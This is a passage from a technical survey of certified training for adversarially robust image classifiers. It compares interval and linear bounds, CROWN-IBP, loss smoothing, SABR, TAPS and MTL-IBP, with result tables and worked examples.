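The same work extended the bound to networks with skip connections, which most modern image classifiers use. It also introduced cascades, in which later networks handle the inputs that earlier ones could not certify, though this lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Wong and colleagues report that the best certified accuracy rose from 94.2% to 96.9% on MNIST at radius 0.1, and from 20% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Later papers usually quote 53.89% for CIFAR-10, with 68.28% clean accuracy, probably because they are citing the result for a single network and the 63.6% came from a cascade.

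The method did badly at larger radii. On MNIST at radius 0.3, it certified 56.9% of images with a clean accuracy of 85.13%, while IBP certified over 91% a few months later. The method also remained slow. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that one MNIST network took 17 minutes to train with IBP and almost 45 hours with this method using 50 random projections.

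### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of bound in CROWN-IBP. The name comes from CROWN, a linear bound much like Wong and Kolter's except for the lower line it uses for an unstable ReLU. CROWN picks the line that leaves the smaller gap below the upper line, which is output ≥ z when u is larger than |l| and output ≥ 0 otherwise. This usually gives a tighter bound on real networks, though not always. In the two-input example above, it gives 0.25 instead of 0.375.

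For each batch of images, CROWN-IBP works as follows:

1. A forward pass with interval arithmetic finds l and u for every hidden neuron.
2. These limits determine the upper and lower lines for each unstable ReLU.
3. A single backward pass starts from the margins and substitutes the lines layer by layer, as in Wong and Kolter's method.
4. At the input, each pixel with a positive coefficient takes its lowest allowed value and each pixel with a negative coefficient its highest, which gives the bound.

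Ordinary CROWN repeats the backward pass for every hidden neuron, while CROWN-IBP runs it only for the margins. For a network with L layers of n neurons each, CROWN takes about Ln times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. The backward pass of CROWN-IBP needs only as much computation as one forward pass per class.

The training loss uses a weighted average of the two bounds:

margin bound = β · (linear bound) + (1 − β) · (interval bound)

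A weighted average of two safe lower bounds is also safe. The linear bound's weight β starts at 1 and falls to 0 while ε rises, so the later epochs use intervals alone. The linear bound helps at the start, when interval bounds are too loose to guide training. Zhang and colleagues tracked the difference between the two bounds and saw it shrink almost to zero as the network adapted to intervals. They kept β at 1 throughout only for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where linear bounds had already beaten IBP.

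They trained the largest of the 2018 IBP architectures with both methods and three schedules for the weight on the clean loss. The table shows the schedule with the highest certified accuracy in each case.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | CROWN-IBP, clean | CROWN-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.92% | 97.25% | 98.83% | 97.76% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.88% | 91.53% | 98.18% | 92.98% |
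| MNIST, 0.4 | 97.26% | 85.20% | 97.83% | 87.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.78% | 44.81% | 71.52% | 53.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.57% | 29.19% | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 31.03% | 21.88% | 33.94% | 23.20% |

CROWN-IBP's gain over IBP is by far the largest at 2/255, the only setting in which training ended on the linear bound. In the other settings, CROWN-IBP is mainly a better way to start IBP, and part of its lead disappeared once plain IBP had better initial weights and more batch normalisation. CROWN-IBP was also more reliable. Among eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, all trained with half the weight in the final loss on clean images, the worst IBP run certified 2% of images, compared with 23% for the worst CROWN-IBP run. CROWN-IBP training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP training.

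The amount of computation still grows with the number of classes, which is a serious obstacle with Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), Xu and colleagues removed this factor with loss fusion, which treats the loss as the network's last layer and bounds it directly. An upper bound on the sum of exponentials in the cross-entropy formula gives an upper bound on the loss. To keep the bound linear, they replace each exponential curve with the straight line joining its endpoints, which lies above the curve. The backward pass then starts from a single number, however many classes there are.

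### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues compared five relaxations under the same conditions: IBP, CROWN, Wong and Kolter's bound, CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1, and hBox, which treats linear layers and stable ReLUs exactly but uses the interval rectangle for unstable ones. To measure tightness, they took an ordinarily trained MNIST network, tried to certify the test set at 100 radii, and computed the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They then trained new networks on each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

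| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 47.1% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | 75.4% | 40.0% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 31.5% | 23.4% | out of memory |

These are all convolutional networks, and IBP is best in every column. CROWN-IBP led by 0.7 points on one of the two fully connected networks they also trained. The pattern held when they changed the initial weights, the learning rate and the optimiser.

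Linear bounds are tighter than interval bounds on average on ordinary networks, but they can be looser on a particular network. The triangle lies inside the interval rectangle, but a one-pass bound uses only one lower line per neuron, and that line can fall below zero, which the ReLU never does. This can make a large difference on networks trained with IBP. On MNIST at 0.3, intervals certified 89.32% of images for a network that Zhang and colleagues trained with IBP, while CROWN certified 34.74% and Wong and Kolter's bound certified 2.23%.

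hBox, however, certifies every image that IBP certifies, on any network. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the best network for hBox must therefore have a certified accuracy at least as high as that of the best network for IBP. Yet training on hBox gave worse results on all four datasets, so at least in this case gradient descent must be failing to find good weights that exist. They explain this failure in terms of continuity and sensitivity.

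A network with a single weight shows how CROWN's bound can jump as the weights change. Let the output be ReLU(z) + 1, where z = x + w and x lies between −1 and 1. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and interval bounds give exactly that. CROWN also gives 1 as long as w is at most zero. Once w passes zero, u becomes larger than |l|, so CROWN switches its lower line from 0 to z, and the bound drops from 1 to w, which is just above 0. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect this jump, so a gradient step can land on the wrong side. hBox has similar jumps where a neuron changes from unstable to stable. IBP and Wong and Kolter's bound have no such jumps.

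Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and write the output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. They measure sensitivity by the highest possible degree of these polynomials. For IBP and hBox it is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear. In the other relaxations, each unstable neuron has a slope u/(u − l) that depends on the weights, and these slopes multiply from layer to layer. By their formula, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has a degree of up to 60,000 under CROWN or Wong and Kolter's bound. High-degree functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. These degrees are worst cases, though, and a high-degree function can still be nearly linear if most of its coefficients are small.

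The two properties are consistent with IBP performing best, since it is the only one of the five relaxations with a continuous loss and low sensitivity. But they do not predict how the other four rank. CROWN-IBP with β = 1 has a discontinuous loss and high sensitivity, yet it beats Wong and Kolter's bound, which has only one of these defects, on all four datasets.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of continuity and tightness. They loosened IBP by widening each interval before a ReLU by a fixed ω at both ends, which keeps the loss continuous. In other versions, the widening varies between 0 and ω, which makes the bounds tighter but adds jumps to the loss. With ω = 3 on MNIST, the continuous version certified 45.4% of images. The discontinuous version with the fewest jumps certified 73.8%, and the one with the most certified 11.3%, the same as a network that always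 gives the same answer. With ω = 0.01, every version certified between 85% and 87%. Many jumps can therefore ruin training, but a few do less harm than loose bounds. However, a larger ω also makes each jump larger, so the experiment does not show whether larger jumps or looser bounds caused the lower scores at ω = 3.

They then looked for a better relaxation by generating combinations of upper and lower lines and training with the most promising ones. None beat IBP, and fixing one property usually made another worse. For example, making CROWN always use the lower line z removes the jump described above but creates a new one where u reaches zero.

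Lee and colleagues offered a related explanation in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021). They attribute the difficulty to a lack of smoothness, meaning that the loss varies a lot along the path training takes. Their theory assumes that the loss cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Jovanović and colleagues object that CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox all violate this assumption because their losses are discontinuous.

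Zhang and colleagues had earlier suspected that linear bounds restrict the weights too much (over-regularisation). They compared CROWN-IBP with the linear-bound method of Wong and colleagues on a small MNIST network as ε rose to 0.3. The size of one layer's weights kept growing under CROWN-IBP, but under the linear bound it stayed flat and then began to shrink at about ε = 0.2, around when certified accuracy fell.

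### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and poor local optima are the problem, removing them should let tighter bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the current weights θ with its average over random changes to them:

smoothed loss(θ) = average of L(θ + η), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

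Averaging turns a jump into a slope and fills in narrow dips. The smoothed loss is provably continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided that L does not grow too fast. On a small network, σ = 0.000001 left the loss almost as rough as before, σ = 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, and σ = 0.0005 flattened nearly everything.

The average can't be computed exactly, so they used two approximations. The first, PGPE, measures the loss with noise added to the weights and again with the same noise subtracted, then moves the weights in the direction of the lower loss. It needs no gradients and accounts properly for jumps in the loss, but each step evaluates the loss at 256 points. They used it on CNN3, a network with only 5,000 to 7,000 weights. The table gives certified accuracy, always measured with a complete verifier.

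| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With ordinary gradients, IBP gives the best result in all four rows, so the paradox does not come from certifying each network with its own training relaxation. With PGPE, CROWN gives the best result in all four. Part of this reversal comes from IBP getting worse. The PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks and, at the two smaller radii, did not use the gradual increase in ε that IBP normally needs. A fairer comparison is between CROWN under PGPE and IBP under ordinary gradients, where CROWN is ahead by 0.3 and 1.3 points at the smaller radii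 and behind by 3.0 and 3.5 at the larger ones.

The second approximation, RGS, averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. It only doubles the computation in a training step and is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, so Balauca and colleagues could train larger networks with it. CNN5 has five layers, and CNN5-L is a wider version. The table again shows certified accuracy and also includes MTL-IBP, which trains on a mixture of an attack's loss and the interval loss.

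| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Weights | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN5 | 166,000 | 95.82% | 96.25% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CNN5-L | 1.25 million | – | 97.17% | – | 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5 | 281,000 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN5-L | 1.25 million | – | 56.36% | – | 59.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 17.2 million | 55.99% | 63.24% | – | – |
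| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN5 | 1.17 million | 13.92% | 18.07% | – | 19.73% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 17.3 million | 19.82% | 27.73% | – | – |

On the same network, CROWN with RGS has the highest certified accuracy in every comparison. It also has the highest clean accuracy, at 72.64% for CNN5-L on CIFAR-10 compared with 70.60% for MTL-IBP. But smoothing accounts for only part of the advantage over IBP. With ordinary gradients, CROWN was already 7.8 points ahead of IBP on CIFAR-10 with CNN5, and smoothing added another 1.8. Together with the earlier results at 2/255, this suggests that the paradox occurs mainly at large radii, although CNN3 is too small to fit the pattern.

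RGS also casts some doubt on the part of the explanation about jumps. A jump contributes nothing to the gradient except at the jump itself, so averaging gradients misses it. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the true smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous. Yet on CNN3 it did slightly better than PGPE on MNIST at 0.1 and 2.2 points better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. PGPE is also limited, because its 256 samples cover only 128 directions among thousands of weights. Still, RGS would be unlikely to do so well if jumps were the main obstacle, so poor local optima are the more likely one.

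At larger radii, smoothing alone was not enough for CROWN to match IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CNN5 reached 25.25% certified accuracy with CROWN and RGS, compared with 29.12% with IBP. Starting from the IBP-trained weights raised the CROWN result to 29.25%, barely above IBP alone. Balauca and colleagues suggest that a large radius makes many more neurons unstable, so the network needs stronger regularisation than CROWN provides. Zhang and colleagues had proposed nearly the opposite, that linear bounds regularise too much at large radii. Both could be right if intervals and linear bounds restrict the weights in different ways, but neither group tested this directly.

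Training on the tighter bound also takes far more compute. On a single GPU, training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 takes one hour with IBP and just over three with MTL-IBP. At the reported 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, 160 epochs of CROWN with RGS take about 350 hours on the same type of GPU. Balauca and colleagues did not have enough compute to train CNN7 this way. MTL-IBP is fast enough to train CNN7, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the resulting network's certified accuracy is 3.9 points higher than that of the best smoothed network, with a clean accuracy of 78.82%.

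## SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP: training between an attack and a bound

MTL-IBP is one of a family of methods that train on a value between the loss an attack finds and the upper bound on the loss given by interval bounds. Training on the interval loss alone over-regularises the network and lowers its clean accuracy, while training on the attack loss alone leaves almost no robustness that can be proved. A value in between can regularise the network just enough for a complete verifier to prove its robustness after training.

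The training losses in SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP are unsound, so a small loss does not prove robustness, even on the training images. The final certificate is still sound because it comes from the verifier, but verification takes more computation. An IBP-trained network usually needs little more than the interval bounds from training, whereas these methods depend on branch and bound and became practical only when verifiers were fast enough.

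### COLT and IBP-R

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) introduced COLT, which combines a relaxation with an attack. COLT first relaxes the set of values that a hidden layer can take to a zonotope, a shape that keeps some of the dependence between neurons that a box discards. An attack then searches the zonotope for hidden values that make the remaining layers misclassify, and training adjusts those layers to resist the attack. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 60.5% certified accuracy and 78.4% clean accuracy, both well above the results of CROWN-IBP.

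COLT's gradient stops at the relaxation, so the earlier layers aren't trained to keep the relaxation tight. COLT therefore trains in stages, starting with the whole network under attack and then moving the split forward layer by layer. Training a four-layer network takes almost two days, and certifying it requires a computationally intensive exact solver. At 8/255, COLT certified 27.5% of images, far fewer than IBP.

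*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) introduced IBP-R, which trains without COLT's stages. IBP-R runs its attacks over a larger ball than the one it aims to certify, and adds a penalty, computed from interval bounds, on the gap between the exact verification problem and its relaxation. For a single unstable ReLU with input bounds l and u, the triangle relaxation has area |l|u/2, which shrinks to zero as the neuron becomes stable. IBP-R trained much faster than COLT and certified 62.0% of images at 2/255, but at 8/255 it also certified less than 28%.

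### SABR: intervals on a small box

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found a method that worked at both radii. SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions, uses ordinary interval bounds but applies them to only a small part of the ball. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. An eight-step PGD attack finds a point in the ball with a high loss.
2. A setting λ between 0 and 1 fixes the radius of a small box at τ = λε.
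3. The box is centred on the attacked point. If it would stick out of the ball, the centre moves inwards until the box fits.
4. Interval arithmetic bounds the margins over the box, and these bounds go into the cross-entropy loss.

With λ = 1 the box fills the ball and SABR is the same as IBP. As λ approaches 0, it becomes adversarial training.

Take the two-input network whose margin intervals could not prove positive:

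m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.5

with x₁ between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. The true margin is 2x₂ + 1.5, so an attack that starts at the centre moves to x₁ = 1, x₂ = −0.5 and finds the true minimum, 0.5. Intervals over the whole ball give −0.5. With λ = 0.4, the small box has radius 0.2, and its centre moves from x₂ = −0.5 to x₂ = −0.3 to stay inside the ball. The box then runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in x₁ and from −0.5 to −0.1 in x₂. The first sum lies between 0.3 and 1.1 and the second between 0.9 and 1.7, so the lower limit of the margin is 0.3 − 1.7 + 1.5 = 0.1. For other values of λ it is 0.5 − λ.

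Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which makes the box a tenth as wide as the ball. With 3,072 input values, the box fills one part in 10³⁰⁷² of the ball's volume, so the method relies heavily on where the box is placed. They tested this by changing one component of SABR at a time, with λ = 0.05, and certifying the first 1,000 test images.

| Version of SABR | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
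|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Box centred on the original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Box at a random place in the ball | 84.1% | 28.3% |
| Single-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Box allowed to stick out of the ball | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds in place of intervals | 80.3% | 56.7% |

Without the attack, certified accuracy falls by more than half. A weak attack recovers most of the lost accuracy. The last row shows the paradox of certified training on a smaller scale, with usually tighter bounds producing a network that is harder to certify.

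Shrinking the box reduces the pressure on the network more than proportionally. If the box is tiny, almost every neuron is either on for the whole box or off for the whole box. Neurons that are on pass their whole interval through the ReLU and the others pass nothing, so the layer multiplies the average width by the share of neurons that are on. In an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network, this share was 26%. If the box is huge, almost every neuron is unstable and the factor is about 50%. These factors multiply from layer to layer. Müller and colleagues proved that the average width after a ReLU grows faster than linearly with the width before it if interval centres are more often negative than positive at every distance from zero. In the example above, the growth is linear only because both ReLUs stay on.

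They also compared the gradients of the training losses using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the similarity with the gradient of the clean loss was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR, so SABR conflicts much less with classifying images correctly. The SABR network could still be verified in practice, since interval bounds left only 3.7% of its neurons unstable over the ball, compared with 1.2% for IBP and 65.5% for adversarial training.

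When Müller and colleagues reduced λ from 1 to 0.0125, clean and adversarial accuracy rose. Certified accuracy fell quickly under interval bounds, although training used these bounds. Under branch and bound, it rose at first because the network was becoming more accurate, then fell once training constrained the network too little for the proofs to succeed. At λ = 1, the two verifiers gave similar certified accuracy.

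For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR uses ReLU shrinking to reduce regularization further. If an unstable neuron's output interval is [0, u], ReLU shrinking replaces it with [0, 0.8u]. The shorter interval can exclude values the neuron takes, so the loss is not guaranteed to bound the worst-case loss, even within the small box.

"Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need" compared SABR's estimate of the worst-case margin with the exact value for 100 images on two small MNIST networks, one trained with IBP and one with SABR. SABR's estimate was generally closer to the exact value than either the interval bound or the result of a 50-step attack. It often missed the worst case, as expected from an unsound loss.

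### TAPS: intervals for the first layers, an attack for the rest

SABR still carries its box through the whole network, and the box widens at each layer. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, which avoids the later part of this growth by splitting the network in two, as COLT does. Interval arithmetic carries the full ball through the first part and produces a box of hidden values. PGD then searches this box for the values that lead to the highest loss after the second part. The box is too large, which exaggerates the loss, but PGD may miss the worst point in it, which understates the loss, so the two errors partly cancel.

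The attack in TAPS can't recover information that IBP lost before the split. Suppose we split the two-input network just after its ReLUs. Each hidden value lies between 0 and 2. The attack chooses 0 for the first and 2 for the second, although no real input produces this pair, and gets a margin of −0.5, the same as IBP. TAPS can improve on IBP only where IBP would have loosened the bound further in the later layers.

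PGD normally searches for a single point with a high cross-entropy loss. The network can classify that point correctly even when it misclassifies other points in the box, each as a different rival class. TAPS therefore runs a separate attack against each rival class and uses the worst margin from each in the loss. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, with only one ReLU layer after the split, clean accuracy was 31% when training with a single attack and 97.9% with separate attacks.

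Unlike COLT, TAPS trains both parts together, which requires a gradient for the first part. The attack returns a point z inside the interval from l to u, and training has to know how z would move if l or u moved. The obvious rule is that z moves with l if it lies exactly on l, and otherwise not at all. But then a tiny change in the box can switch the gradient on or off, and most hidden values get no gradient. Mao and colleagues replace this rule with a gradient connector:

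rate at which z moves with l = max(0, 1 − (z − l) / (c(u − l)))

They set c = 0.5, so the rate is 1 when z is at the lower limit, 0.5 when z is a quarter of the way to the upper limit, and 0 from the midpoint onwards. The rule for the upper limit is the mirror image. These rates give the first layers a steady signal to shrink the box on the side where the attack succeeds, although they are not true derivatives.

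The last component is ordinary IBP. Training minimises the product of the TAPS loss and the IBP loss, so an image contributes little if either is small. A weight scales the TAPS part of the gradient relative to the IBP part. Mao and colleagues varied this weight on MNIST at radius 0.3.

| Weight on the TAPS gradient | Clean | Adversarial | Certified | Mean certification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
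| Interval loss only | 97.60% | 93.37% | 93.15% | 2.3 s |
| 1 | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% | 4.5 s |
| 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 6.9 s |
| 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 15.7 s |
| 15 | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% | 42.8 s |
| 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS loss only | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% | 817 s |

The last three rows cover only the part of the test set that the verifier got through in two days. Further down the table, the networks resist attacks about as well or slightly better, but the verifier takes longer and longer. It fails on most images for the network in the last row, so that network may be as robust as the others even though this can't be proved.

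The position of the split has a similar effect. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, placing the split before the last five ReLU layers instead of at the end of the network, which is plain IBP, raised clean accuracy from 67.3% to 75.1% and certified accuracy from 56.1% to 61.6%, while the share of images that intervals could certify fell from 53.5% to 24.4%. At 8/255, certified accuracy improved only with one ReLU layer after the split, rising from 34.6% to 35.1%, and fell to 33.1% with two. Mao and colleagues found signs that training itself was failing with more layers after the split. Even when they measured robustness with the attack covering more layers, the network trained with one ReLU layer after the split scored better than networks trained with the attack covering those same layers.

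TAPS reduces the pressure only on later layers, and SABR's small box still grows large in those layers. STAPS combines the two by carrying SABR's small box, instead of the full ball, through the first part of the network. On Tiny ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from 20.8% to 22.2%, with slightly higher clean accuracy, but the best STAPS network took ten days to train on one graphics processor.

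### MTL-IBP and other expressive losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, suspected that the elaborate ways of combining attacks and bounds mattered less than having a single setting that moves smoothly from one to the other. They call a family of losses expressive if a number α between 0 and 1 controls it in the following way:

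- at α = 0 it equals the loss at the attacked point;
- at α = 1 it equals the verified loss;
- in between it never leaves the range between these two;
- it rises continuously with α.

SABR meets these conditions with λ as α, since a larger box always contains the smaller ones. De Palma and colleagues tested their idea with three expressive losses, each as simple as they could make it. Here, m_adv denotes the margins at the attacked point, m_int denotes the interval bounds on the margins, and L_adv and L_int are the corresponding losses.

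CC-IBP: the loss L at the margins (1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_int
MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_int
Exp-IBP: L_adv^(1−α) · L_int^α

CC stands for convex combinations and MTL for multi-task learning, because MTL-IBP treats resisting attacks and being provable as two tasks.

In the two-input example, the attack's margin is 0.5 and the interval bound is −0.5. With two classes, the loss at margin m is log(1 + exp(−m)), so L_adv = 0.474 and L_int = 0.974. With α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives 0.9 × 0.474 + 0.1 × 0.974 = 0.524. CC-IBP mixes the margins to get 0.4, which has a loss of 0.513, and Exp-IBP gives 0.509. All three are above the true worst-case loss of 0.474 because the attack found the minimum margin. If the attack had stopped at a margin of 1, L_adv would have been 0.313 and MTL-IBP would have given 0.379, well below the true loss.

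The MTL-IBP loss is never below either of the others at the same α, and the difference can be large. Suppose that an image has a margin of 10 under attack and an interval bound of −2, so the network easily resists the attack but the interval bound is too loose to prove robustness. With α = 0.01, CC-IBP mixes these into a margin of 9.88 and a loss of only 0.00005, so the image has almost no effect on training. MTL-IBP keeps 1% of the interval loss, or 0.021, so training still pushes the interval bound up.

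Gowal and colleagues had already mixed the interval loss with the clean loss, and in 2021 Fan and Li tried an equal mixture of the adversarial and interval losses as a baseline for a more complicated method. De Palma and colleagues kept α constant during training and tuned it for each dataset and radius. The table shows MTL-IBP's results with CNN7 under three verifiers. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The linear bounds come from CROWN, or from interval propagation where that gives tighter bounds.

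| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | α | Clean | Certified, intervals | Certified, linear bounds | Certified, branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.01 | 99.25% | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.08 | 98.80% | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.004 | 80.11% | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 53.35% | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 37.56% | 0.11% | 23.65% | 26.09% |
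| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 20.15% | 1.41% | 10.87% | 12.13% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the interval loss has a weight, α, of just 0.4%. It helps even though interval bounds are too loose to certify any test image on the resulting network. Branch and bound certifies 63% of the test images. At 8/255, where branch and bound is less effective, the best α is much larger, and it adds less than a percentage point to what intervals certify. These scores are somewhat optimistic because De Palma and colleagues tuned α on the evaluation images, as is usual in the field.

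To certify a radius of 2/255, they also let the attack range over 4.2/255, more than twice as far, while computing the interval bounds over 2/255. This shifts the balance towards the attack, much like SABR's ReLU shrinking. The attacked point can then lie outside the ball, so the loss no longer strictly fits their definition.

As α rises, clean accuracy falls steadily, while certified accuracy under branch and bound may rise and then fall, as it does with SABR's box size. Exp-IBP is the hardest to tune, since at 2/255 it works well only for α very close to 0.1. Kaulen and colleagues later tuned all the training settings together and found that λ and α strongly affected the balance between clean and certified accuracy on every benchmark.

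The attack matters much more at small radii than at large ones. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked image in MTL-IBP with the original and raised α to compensate, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 63.2% to 36.1% at 2/255. At 8/255 it fell only from 35.4% to 33.6%, and clean accuracy rose by 2.3 points. A single-step attack did nearly as well as an eight-step attack at 2/255 and slightly better at 8/255. It also cut training time on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from five hours to three.

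The best evidence that the exact formula matters little comes from Tiny ImageNet. Müller and colleagues trained SABR there with λ = 0.4 and reached 20.5% certified accuracy and 28.9% clean accuracy. De Palma and colleagues retrained it with λ = 0.01 and a 50 times stronger penalty on the size of the weights, and reached 25.9% certified and 38.7% clean accuracy. Their three new losses reached between 26.1% and 26.4% certified accuracy, so four quite different formulas give almost the same certified accuracy once tuned. This supports the view that expressivity is enough for good results. It is weaker evidence that expressivity is necessary, because showing that would require equally careful tuning of losses that lack it.

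### Why a closer estimate need not give a better network

The work on SABR and TAPS attributed their success to how closely their losses track the true worst-case loss. On a small MNIST network, Mao and colleagues found that SABR's mean error was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's. But their experiments also cast doubt on this explanation. The TAPS loss was the most accurate they measured, yet training on it alone gave a network with 17.5% certified accuracy. They got the best network by training on the product of the TAPS loss and the much less accurate IBP loss.

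De Palma and colleagues tested the explanation directly. They held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained networks on the rest with five values of α for each loss and radius. They could not compute the exact worst-case loss, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class on 100 held-out images to get an upper bound on it. For each loss, they then picked the α that made the training loss closest on average to this bound and the α that gave the lowest sum of the clean loss and the bound. Finally, they retrained with these values on all the training images and evaluated on the test set. Each cell below gives α, then clean and certified accuracy.

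| Radius and loss | Closest to the worst case | Lowest sum of losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, CC-IBP | 0.003: 81.93%, 61.12% | 0.01: 79.95%, 63.70% |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 0.003: 79.86%, 62.43% | 0.007: 79.26%, 63.33% |
| 2/255, SABR | 0.003: 81.48%, 60.01% | 0.01: 79.69%, 63.33% |
| 8/255, CC-IBP | 0.7: 51.45%, 35.29% | 0.5: 53.62%, 35.11% |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 0.3: 57.15%, 33.84% | 0.3: 57.15%, 33.84% |
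| 8/255, SABR | 0.7: 51.95%, 35.01% | 0.4: 57.23%, 33.47% |

At 2/255, the closest estimate gave lower certified accuracy for all three losses, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. The better networks were trained with a loss that overestimated the worst case. This result is fairly secure, because the loss was above the branch-and-bound value, which is itself an upper bound on the true worst case. At 8/255, a loss below the branch-and-bound value gave a better balance of clean and certified accuracy, but that value may be too high, so the loss may not have been below the true worst case. The gain was entirely in clean accuracy. The closest estimate gave slightly higher certified accuracy for CC-IBP and 1.5 points higher for SABR.

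One reason for this pattern is that the worst-case loss measures robustness but not how hard it is to prove. The two-input network above has the same margin in the ball as 2·ReLU(x₂ + 0.5) + 0.5, which intervals can certify. Both have a worst-case loss of 0.474, so training on a perfect estimate of that loss would not favor the provable one. A loss that includes some of the bound's looseness is lower for the provable network. At small radii, where the attack part of the loss leaves the network hard to verify, including a little more of this looseness raises certified accuracy.

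Clean accuracy, by contrast, improves when the loss understates the worst case. The worst-case loss has no separate term for unmodified images, and at 8/255 a network trained to be robust to every allowed change misclassifies many that it could otherwise get right. The value of a loss is also a poor guide to its gradient, which training follows. Using CROWN-IBP bounds in SABR lowered certified accuracy by four points, probably because the loss was harder to minimise.

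## Distillation from adversarially trained teachers

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones on clean images and resist attacks better, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about their robustness. Two 2026 methods, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, train a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher while also training it on interval bounds. The student keeps part of the teacher's accuracy and is far easier to certify.

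### Learning from another network's outputs

This kind of imitation is known as distillation, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave it its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A classifier's scores zᵢ become probabilities through the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, and higher values make the probabilities more even. Ordinary training uses hard labels, which demand a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Distillation uses soft targets, the teacher's own probabilities. A teacher might give a picture 90% for cat, 8% for dog and 2% for everything else, which also conveys that cats look more like dogs than like lorries. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities p_T and the student's p_S:

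KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σᵢ p_T,i · log(p_T,i / p_S,i)

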